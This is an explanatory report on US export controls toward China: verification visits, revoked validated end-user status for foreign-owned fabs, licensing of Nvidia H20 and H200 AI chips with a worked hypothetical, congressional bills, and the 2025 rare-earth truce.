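Unlike most relief from US controls, the 60-day policy let the Chinese government earn relief for its companies by arranging a visit before a known deadline. BIS then published the name of each company it removed from the Unverified List or moved to the harsher list.

Coming off the Unverified List brought a company limited relief. It could use licence exceptions again, but anyone selling it advanced AI chips still needed a licence and faced the presumption of denial. Beijing could not get the chip controls relaxed by allowing more visits, but the policy could reduce a long-running dispute over inspections that had led the US to add Chinese companies to its lists.

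BIS gave the same reason for adding all 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List in October 2022, that it could not complete a satisfactory check "for reasons outside the U.S. Government's control." That phrase could apply whether the company could not be found or a ministry did not cooperate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the notice how many checks the Chinese government had blocked, or measure how much its conduct improved.

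### What an inspector can see

The visits are limited in number and in what they can reveal. BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad to cover the whole world, though other American officials can help with checks. In China the ministry knows about each visit in advance, so a company that wants to hide something has time to move it. Company staff may also speak less freely in front of officials from their own government.

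Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily that the ministry routinely "constrained" checks when she was in government, sometimes giving American officials only half a day. She supported Axelrod's policy for this reason, but the policy only penalises a government that prevents a check. A ministry that allows a short, closely supervised visit might meet the deadline without letting inspectors learn much.

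These checks, like the supercomputer visits of the 1990s, can confirm where a machine is but not what it has been calculating. They also miss chips that a Chinese company rents in another country.

### A channel for talking about enforcement

On 28 August 2023, during her visit, Raimondo and the Chinese commerce minister, Wang Wentao, announced an "export control enforcement information exchange." Officials from both sides held the first meeting the next day at the ministry in Beijing. Raimondo said the exchange would reduce misunderstanding of American security policy, but she also said she would not negotiate over national security.

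The channel could therefore help with practical matters, such as explaining why BIS wanted to visit a company or what evidence BIS would accept, but neither side could use it to propose changing a control.

There is little public sign that the exchange has met since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng have since discussed export controls in broader trade talks, where negotiators, unlike officials in the exchange, can offer to suspend a control in return for concessions. But senior politicians are unlikely to spend time on the sort of problem the exchange suited, such as a delayed visit to a laboratory in Wuhan.

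### Approval in advance

Validated end user status takes the opposite approach to the Unverified List. BIS and other agencies vet a foreign site first, and suppliers can then send it an agreed range of controlled goods without applying for a licence each time. BIS created the status in 2007, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was one of the first companies to get it. The scheme therefore began as a way to ease trade with trusted customers in China, including Chinese companies. BIS has since created a version for data centres outside China.

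The October 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment threatened three foreign companies with large plants in China. South Korea's Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an. SK Hynix, also South Korean, makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND flash in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. All these plants rely on American equipment, software and spare parts, so a strict licensing policy could eventually have stopped production.

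BIS first gave the companies temporary waivers. In October 2023 it expanded the validated end user status of the Samsung and SK Hynix plants, which let them receive most American equipment and technology with no end date. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), BIS said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid harmful disruption to chip supplies. TSMC's Nanjing plant received the status in 2024.

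This relief settled a problem between the United States and its partners. South Korea's government wanted the country's two largest chipmakers to keep operating their plants in China, and the United States wanted South Korean support for its controls. China also benefited, because the plants employ people there and supply Chinese customers. But the United States asked China for nothing in return and kept its rules for Chinese-owned plants as strict as before.

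### Withdrawal without a breach

On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would end the arrangement. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and said that the companies would now need licences, like their competitors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's formal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), ended the validated end-user status of the Samsung plant and the two SK Hynix plants from 31 December. The only reason BIS gave was that the committee in charge of the scheme had decided to remove the plants. It did not mention any misuse of equipment, failed inspection or broken condition. BIS expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. TSMC said that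 its Nanjing plant would also lose the status on 31 December, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

The supposedly indefinite permission of 2023 had lasted just over two years. The plants' owners were in one respect worse off than ZTE, whose settlement listed the conduct that would bring back its ban, because they could do nothing to guarantee that their permission would continue. The South Korean government had helped arrange the relief but could not stop its withdrawal.

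BIS could reply that a privilege for a few foreign companies was unfair to everyone else, and that equipment in China might one day help Chinese chipmakers. A government is entitled to change its policy for such reasons. But relief that can be withdrawn for them is less useful for settling a dispute, even with an ally, because the other side cannot secure it by behaving well.

### Permission one year at a time

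BIS issued annual licences, which spared the plants from applying for every shipment. Before their validated end user status expired, Samsung and SK Hynix received licences covering equipment for all of 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. TSMC announced on 1 January 2026 that it had received an annual licence for Nanjing.

The yearly licences are stricter than the old status. They allow certain equipment up to a fixed quantity and exclude equipment for more advanced technology or extra capacity, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). In early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its licence for 2027. A chip plant costs billions of dollars and runs for many years, so it is hard for a company to plan around a permission that may change every January.

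The companies have responded by spending sooner. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 while access to Western tools becomes less predictable. Huawei built up its stocks for a similar reason in 2019. When a government uses yearly permission to keep a foreign plant dependent on its goodwill, the owner will try to reduce that dependence.

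SK Hynix and BIS also disagree over what counts as an expansion. In 2023 the company built a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, in a second plant at Dalian, but left it empty. It now wants to install American equipment there and argues that this would not expand the site. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the company in late October 2026 that he did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade plants or add capacity. BIS had not formally refused the licence by early November.

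SK Hynix is now in effect offering investment in America in return for relief in China. Its subsidiary Solidigm plans to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York state, and SK Hynix says the extra production in Dalian would help to pay for them. The Standard's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* reports that Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November. The Treasury, which would also have to waive its limits on investment in China, was waiting to see what Commerce did. This control therefore now has a bargaining purpose too, though the other party is a company from an allied country.

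Beijing has tried to exploit the friction. After the Dalian dispute became public, the state-run Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, thinks China has an obvious interest in separating Seoul from Washington, but still sees reason to worry that American policy has neglected the South Korean companies' interests.

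Congress could restrict the plants further. In November 2026 members of both parties were trying to add several export control bills to the annual defence act. One of them, the MATCH Act, would limit China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt matching controls. VietnamPlus' *Mỹ thúc đẩy siết xuất khẩu chip sang Trung Quốc* reports that the bill could make it harder for Samsung and SK Hynix to import tools for their Chinese plants, though negotiators may still change or drop it.

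## Licences for Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips in China

The yearly licences for Samsung and SK Hynix cover chipmaking tools. In 2025 the United States also began licensing sales of AI chips to Chinese buyers, first Nvidia's H20 and then the much faster H200. By May 2026 BIS had approved sales of almost 880,000 chips. Chinese officials kept nearly all of them out until the summer, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping.

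### A chip designed to fit under the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023. The chip performs about 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The lower of BIS's two classes of controlled chip, 3A090.b, started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with at least 3.2 TPP per square millimetre. The H20 had about 2.9, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

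The thresholds did not cover memory speed. The H20 calculates at about 15% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which BIS had banned from China, but it exchanges data with its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. Memory speed matters for inference, which is running a finished AI model to produce answers, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model from memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference and urged BIS to block the chip.

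In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July, the company said that officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare earth magnets, which fits Bessent's description of the H20 as a bargaining chip.

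In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales in China, and said he had first asked for 20%. At the end of that month, Nvidia reported that the government had not published a regulation to collect the money.

Nvidia soon had little H20 revenue to share. China's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

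### The offer of the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25%. He wrote that he had told President Xi and that Xi had responded positively, but he mentioned no Chinese promise in return. The two governments had agreed a trade truce a few weeks earlier.

The H200 was a far larger concession than the H20, with a TPP nearly seven times as high. It was the predecessor of Blackwell, then Nvidia's leading chip family. Trump had earlier considered selling China a slower version of Blackwell but backed away, according to Newsmax's *US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025).

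His stated aim was to keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). This argument is about competition and would apply whether or not Beijing did anything for Washington.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the offer into its regulations, making chips eligible for case-by-case review if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

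The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if Nvidia sends the same chip to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, or ships it to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China.

To get case-by-case review, the exporter must meet nine conditions. Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 40,000 H200s to a cloud company in Hangzhou. It has already shipped one million to American customers and 100,000 to China. (The company and all these figures are invented.)

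1. **Sales record and specifications.** Nvidia reports the million American sales, along with the chip's TPP, memory and connection speeds, memory capacity and power use. It explains any change to the chip since launch.
2. **American supply.** Nvidia shows that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that no factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for American users will go to the Chinese order. This is easiest if the 40,000 chips are already in a warehouse.
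3. **Volume cap.** China's total may not exceed 50% of what Nvidia has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip's launch. The limit is therefore 500,000, and the sale would bring China's total to 140,000.
4. **No military or blacklisted users.** Nvidia confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work, that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, and that no such party will get remote access.
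5. **Customer screening.** The Hangzhou company describes how it checks the identity of its customers, and Nvidia passes this on to BIS.
6. **List of remote users.** The company plans to rent computing power to a games studio in Shenzhen and a bank in Minsk. Nvidia must name both, because the rule covers users based in China, Belarus, Russia and five other places, or owned by companies based there.
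7. **Limits on cloud customers.** If the studio trains a model on the chips, it may not pass the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Barred parties may not use the model remotely either.
8. **Physical security.** Nvidia describes how the company guards the building.
9. **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample from every shipment there, to confirm that the chips are no faster than Nvidia has claimed.

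The rule's introduction states the cap as a number of chips, and the binding text as total TPP. The two give the same limit when only one chip model is involved. In the example, Nvidia has shipped 15.8 billion TPP to American customers, so China's limit is 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 chips.

The cap also prevents Nvidia from selling another chip made only for China, as it did with the H20. Sales of a chip in China are limited to half its American sales, so if a chip had no American sales, Nvidia could sell none in China.

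The condition on model weights may be the hardest for Chinese companies to accept, because several of them publish their models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop a customer of the Hangzhou company from publishing a model it had trained on these chips, since the customer could not name everyone who might download the model.

Meeting all nine conditions gets Nvidia's licence application reviewed but does not guarantee approval. The Commerce Department sends the application to the State, Energy and War departments, which have 30 days to comment. If officials cannot agree, the decision can go to the president.

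### How the government collects its 25%

The 25% charge is an import tariff that Trump imposed in a proclamation on 14 January 2026. The separate licensing rule contains no charge, although some press reports say it does. Trump used an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for processing a licence.

The 25% tariff applies to a narrow range of chips that includes the H200 and MI325X. It exempts chips that stay in the United States for use in data centres and for most other purposes. An H200 that comes from Taiwan to the United States for testing and then goes to China is not exempt, so the importer pays the tariff. This gives the Treasury its share without formally taxing an export.

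### What BIS approved

The public learned the details of the licences on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's licensing records up to 11 May. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

BIS had formally denied only one of 54 licence applications, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). It had approved 21, returned nine without a decision, and was still reviewing 23. Returning an application also stops the sale, as happened with most of the computer exports that needed licences in 1998.

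Five of the nine returned applications covered over 1.1 million chips that Nvidia wanted to send to ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where the presumption of denial still applied. The other roughly 1.4 million unapproved chips were in the four other returned applications, the one denied application and the 23 under review, though BIS may have cut some of them from applications it approved.

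BIS probably could not have approved everything. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had sold about 4 million Hopper chips outside China, including H100s and H200s, so half of its American H200 sales would be well under 2 million.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest approvals. BIS allowed Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It allowed AMD to sell 75,000 each to the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The seven identical figures suggest that officials applied a limit to each pairing of buyer and supplier, though the January rule contains no such limit. Alibaba had sought about 950,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

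Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, and all four are now on a Pentagon list of companies that it says help China's military. Being on the list does not itself prohibit exports. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June.

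Mast also said that Nvidia's applications named two companies suspected of being smuggling fronts, Maginfra and New Matrix. The New York Times had found their offices empty, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales to them. Every application from Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low, which is a reason to doubt the exporters' own assurances. BIS says in the rule that it will routinely check these assurances by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but checks inside China would still need the Chinese government's permission.

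### What reached China

| Date in 2026 | Progress of the sales |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Nvidia had sold no H200s to China |
| 11 May | BIS had approved 879,868 chips, and none had shipped |
| 14 July | "Very few" had shipped |
| By 21 August | ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries |
| August to October | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips |
| 17 November | Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them |

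*Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives the February figure, citing a Commerce Department official's testimony. Nvidia had hoped to start shipping by mid-February and expected to fill its first orders, for 40,000 to 80,000 chips, from stock. In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been minimal. Shepardson and Freifeld reported the same day that a unit of ZTE was among the latest companies to win approval, eight years after a ban nearly destroyed ZTE.

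By July the main obstacle was China's own restrictions. Beijing was considering whether to let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had asked for, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Beijing then began granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed chips outside the mainland. Those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

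The $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October was about 2.2% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, which is a rough guess, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Some of these may have been sitting in Hong Kong, so the revenue does not show how many were in use.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. Jensen Huang, the most prominent advocate of the sales, had left as chief executive the week before, BIS had just announced its rule on remote access, and Congress was demanding answers about smuggling. Any of these could have made the remaining sales seem not worth pursuing.

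### Why Beijing held back

The Chinese government turned away many H200s, even though it had complained about American chip controls since 2022 and Chinese companies had ordered far more of the chips than BIS would approve.

One explanation is that China wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs to make its own AI chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese negotiators had asked for this. The United States instead offered finished chips that would compete with Huawei's.

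American officials had also been open about their motives. Trump said the H200 would reduce demand for Chinese chips. In July 2025 Lutnick had said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. According to the Financial Times, Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and regulators began discouraging purchases of the H20 soon afterwards. If Washington thought the sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers, Beijing had good reason to limit them.

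The supply was also unreliable. The United States had allowed the H20, banned it and allowed it again within about four months, and in 2024 it had revoked licences to supply Huawei without accusing anyone of a breach. A company that built its data centres around the H200 would risk losing its supply in the same way. Chinese officials also said they feared that American chips might contain tracking functions.

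Chinese companies could also buy chips from Huawei and other domestic makers or rent better Nvidia chips abroad, though these alternatives were not equally good. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, the Chinese AI company Moonshot had a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips and cancelled it after the new American rule in November.

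Beijing let in a limited number of H200s because its AI companies were still short of computing power, and the limit left most of the market to Chinese chipmakers. The Hong Kong condition is harder to explain this way, since chips without electricity provide no computing power. It may have been a compromise that let companies use their American licences before Beijing decided whether to admit the chips.

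### The case for selling

David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, made the main strategic argument for the sales, which is that Huawei will have less money and less incentive to catch up with Nvidia if Chinese companies can buy good American chips. Programmers who learn to use Nvidia's software also find it hard to switch. Nvidia, which has a financial interest in the sales, has argued that selling to China helps American national security.

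Whether this is right depends on how many chips China can make. Each H200 may replace a Huawei chip if Huawei has trouble finding customers, but adds to China's total if Huawei already sells everything it can produce. In December 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, asked the Commerce Department for its assessment of how good China's best chips are and how many China could make.

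Beijing's reaction weakens the argument in either case. Chinese companies can become dependent on American chips only if their government lets them, and Beijing seems to have taken Sacks's reasoning as a warning.

Revenue is a weaker reason for the policy, because a 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise only $600 million, even if customs officials valued them at their full sale price.

When BIS issued the January rule, Kessler defended it on narrower grounds, saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." This is the argument for a sliding scale. By November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but it was still far better than the H20, and no American chip as powerful had ever been legal to sell in China.

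### The case against

Opponents worry mainly about military use. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The rule bars military users, but an army can later use a model trained for an online shop, and none of the rule's nine conditions would reliably detect this.

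Mast also argued that AI helps to improve other AI, so a country that gets ahead tends to get further ahead (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). If so, selling China chips now harms the United States more than their present military value suggests. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that witnesses at the same hearing doubted that China was about to overtake the United States. Supporters of the sales could reply that a country with a comfortable lead can safely sell its older chips, but the witnesses warned against the sales because they thought these would shrink the lead.

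After Mast released the records, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said approving so many chips for companies on the Pentagon's list "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review." BIS replied that several agencies take part in each decision. The stock analyst Stacy Rasgon thought approving about a quarter of the chips requested showed some selectivity. But a quarter of a very large request may still be too much, and BIS has not explained how it chose.

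Another concern is what China would ask for next. Jake Sullivan had said that these controls should not be negotiable, and the events of 2025 give his view some support. The United States gave way on the H20 in July, and Trump considered allowing a slower Blackwell chip in the autumn. In November, Bessent suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in a year or two, once Nvidia had much better ones. Trump offered the H200 in December.

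Both Nvidia and Beijing pressed for a better chip, but Washington never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell to China. A year after the H200 announcement, the limit on how advanced a chip Nvidia can sell there has not changed. This suggests that one concession did not make the next inevitable, though Beijing's lack of interest in the H200 also gave Washington little reason to offer more.

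### The AI OVERWATCH Act

On 19 December 2025, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes the bill as treating sales of AI chips to American adversaries much like arms sales. The government would have to notify Congress before licensing a chip at least as capable as the H20, and lawmakers would have 30 days to consider the licence.

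Republicans were uneasy about the chip sales but mostly avoided criticising Trump in public, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). In January several commentators attacked the bill online, and Sacks shared a post that called it a plot by Trump's opponents. The campaign may have backfired, as one person told reporters that it had improved the bill's chances, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*.

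The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January. Roll Call (2026) reports that Mast's final version drew partly on technical advice from the Trump administration, so the White House was not united against it. That version added a "restricted" tier, which Meeks said would stop sales of Blackwell chips.

In late June, Mast filed an amendment on the same subject with the House Rules Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July, Forkast still described the Act as moving through Congress. The Act does not appear to have become law by late November 2026, when lawmakers were looking for export control bills to add to the annual defence act.

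Even if the bill passes, Congress might rarely block a sale. It has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval, because the president can veto one. The 30 days would mainly give opponents time and information. Mast obtained much of that information anyway under the 2018 law, though six months after the approvals.

The bill would also make it harder for a president to trade chips for Chinese concessions. A promise of a licence would be less credible because the president would have to wait to see whether Congress objected, and the president could not offer the best chips, which would fall in the restricted tier. Supporters would count this as an advantage.

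### Did the licences reduce tension?

The July 2025 decision to reverse the three-month-old ban on H20 sales to China probably reduced tension. Lutnick and Bessent both tied it to talks in which China was also making concessions. The Chinese government could cite the reversal as a gain, even though it then told companies not to buy the chip.

The H200 licences had much less effect. China made no public promise in return, and there is no sign that it changed any of its own restrictions in response. Forkast suggests that Washington used the licences mainly for political signalling and leverage in negotiations. But Beijing kept refusing the chips, which left Washington with little leverage and made relaxing the H200 control less valuable as a concession.

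The main change was in who blocked sales. Until January 2026, US officials would have rejected nearly any application. For the next six months, BIS approved sales but Chinese officials held them up. Then, just as deliveries were growing, Nvidia stopped them itself. It could do so even though neither government had announced an end to the H200 licences, because a licence permits sales but does not require them.

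A Chinese refusal is still better for relations between the two governments than an American one. Alibaba had little reason to blame Washington for chips that its own government blocked, and Beijing had no cause to retaliate. The licences therefore removed a grievance for a while, even though few chips arrived. But many of the largest requests were for data centres outside China. BIS never relaxed its policy for those, and it tightened the rules in November.

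## The US–China truce since 2025: each side suspends a rule

When President Trump offered China the H200 in December 2025, he made no public demand in return. A few weeks earlier, in Busan, South Korea, he and President Xi had agreed to a more explicit exchange. The United States suspended a rule that widened its Entity List, and China suspended new controls on rare earths and other materials. Both governments have since renewed these suspensions until January 2027. The truce did not change US limits on AI chips, but each government suspended an export control in exchange for the other doing the same, which neither had offered to do between 2022 and 2024.

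### Chip design software for rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use some of them in strong, compact magnets for car motors, hard drives and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, MOFCOM began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. The same day it put 16 American companies on its export control list, which barred Chinese exporters from sending them goods with both civilian and military uses. It also put 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site. The two countries kept raising tariffs until the American rate on Chinese goods reached 145%.

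Negotiators met in Geneva in May and agreed to pause most of the new tariffs for 90 days. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), called the result the first joint statement on trade with China in many years. The statement did not mention export controls by name, but China promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken since 2 April, and American officials expected this to restart rare earth shipments. China issued licences slowly, and on 30 May Trump accused it of breaking the agreement.

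According to the law firm HSF Kramer, BIS was meanwhile adding restrictions of its own. On the day of the Geneva statement, it warned that any use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips might breach US export law. In late May, Cadence and Synopsys, two leading makers of chip design software, revealed that BIS had sent them letters requiring licences for sales to China. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales to particular buyers, but these covered all of China. Washington also held up exports of jet engines and ethane, a raw material for plastics.

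The two sides met again in London on 9 and 10 June and settled the terms on 24 June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States would "take down our countermeasures" in return for rare earths. On 2 July Synopsys announced that BIS had withdrawn its letter, and reports followed a day later that Washington had lifted the curbs on jet engines and ethane. China promised to approve licence applications that met its conditions but kept the licensing requirement. The United States also kept its warning about Ascend chips.

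The software curb lasted about five weeks. BIS could end it quickly because it had acted by letter and had no published rule to amend. It had also imposed the curb after the rare earth dispute began, so withdrawing it only restored the access China had in April. HSF Kramer saw no sign that the deal covered anything beyond the measures the two governments had taken since April. Both governments had now seen that one could get relief from the other's restrictions by first adding a restriction of its own.

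### Two far-reaching rules

In August the governments extended the tariff pause to 10 November 2025. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could usually buy American goods if it was not listed itself. The rule extended the parent's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties held 50% or more, directly or through other companies.

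Suppose that a listed chipmaker owns 30% of a company in Suzhou and a listed research institute owns 25%. Together they own 55%, so an American supplier would need a licence to sell to the company. Officials would apply the stricter of the two owners' licensing policies, even if it was the one for the institute, which has the smaller share. According to Mondaq, a seller who knew that a listed party held some shares, but not how many, had to find out or apply for a licence.

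BIS intended the Affiliates Rule to stop listed companies from trading through legally separate subsidiaries. The US Treasury had long used a similar ownership test for financial sanctions. The rule applied worldwide, but Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) notes that lawyers expected it to affect China most, because so many listed parties are there. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that suspending the rule for a year would avoid only 245 licence applications. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, since many sellers would drop a doubtful customer without applying.

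On 9 October MOFCOM published six announcements. Nos. 55 to 58 required licences for synthetic diamond and other super-hard materials, rare earth processing equipment, five more rare earths, and materials for lithium batteries. No. 62 covered rare earth technology and barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign producers without permission.

No. 61 had the widest scope. The law firm Pillsbury describes it as China's first attempt to control foreign-made goods as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed MOFCOM's permission to send listed goods to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. For example, a German company could have needed a licence to sell South Korea a $50,000 component containing $50 worth of these metals. MOFCOM said it would decide case by case on goods for making advanced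 chips and for AI research with potential military uses, so Beijing could have gained a say over parts of the supply chain for American AI chips.

The announcements came ten days after the Affiliates Rule and were likely a response to it, although officials had probably been preparing such detailed controls for longer. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Negotiators then met in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi met in Busan on October 30.

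### The exchange at Busan

MOFCOM announced the truce's central bargain, in which the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and China would suspend its October controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists more promises by both sides. The table shows the export controls, company lists and port fees that the two governments suspended.

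| Measure | Imposed by | Suspended from | First end date | Extended to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 November 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Fees on Chinese ships in American ports | United States | 10 November 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 9 January 2027 |
| October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and super-hard materials (Nos. 55–58, 61 and 62) | China | 7 November 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
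| Ban in principle on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and super-hard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite (No. 46 of 2024, second clause) | China | 9 November 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| Export control listing of 16 American companies, April 2025 | China | May 2025, renewed that November | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| "Unreliable entity" measures against 11 American companies, April 2025 | China | May 2025, renewed that November | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
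| Fees on American ships in Chinese ports | China | 10 November 2025 | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

The United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points, and both countries kept other tariff increases on hold. China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028, to end its investigations of American chip companies, and to help Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports.

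In one respect, China gave up less than it seemed to, because many of the controls it suspended had not yet taken effect. Four of its October announcements were due to start on 8 November, the day after MOFCOM suspended them, and most of No. 61 would have applied only from December. The US Affiliates Rule, by contrast, had been in force for about six weeks.

China made a more substantial concession when it suspended its mineral ban, which had been in force since December 2024. The ban was retaliation for US controls that the United States has kept in place.

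### What stayed in force

The White House listed no American concession on AI chips or chipmaking machines. The Entity List remained in effect, and BIS could still add a Chinese subsidiary to it by name. The H200 rule of January 2026 was a separate American decision that the truce did not require.

China also kept important controls. Its exporters still may not send goods with military uses to the American armed forces or their suppliers. They still need licences for tungsten, indium and several other metals under a February 2025 rule. They also need licences for the seven rare earths that MOFCOM added in April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets.

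Under China's suspension of its mineral ban, exporters of gallium, germanium and antimony must still apply for ordinary licences, but officials no longer refuse them by default, according to *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Two months after China's change, BIS made much the same one for the H200.

The White House described larger Chinese concessions than MOFCOM did. It announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals, and called this the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. Pillsbury found no mention of general licences in MOFCOM's announcements after the summit.

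### A rule that returns by default

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule with a single notice that removed it from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and set it to return a year later, with no end date. The rule would return without further action by officials. By contrast, controls under the temporary codes for new technologies lapse unless BIS acts.

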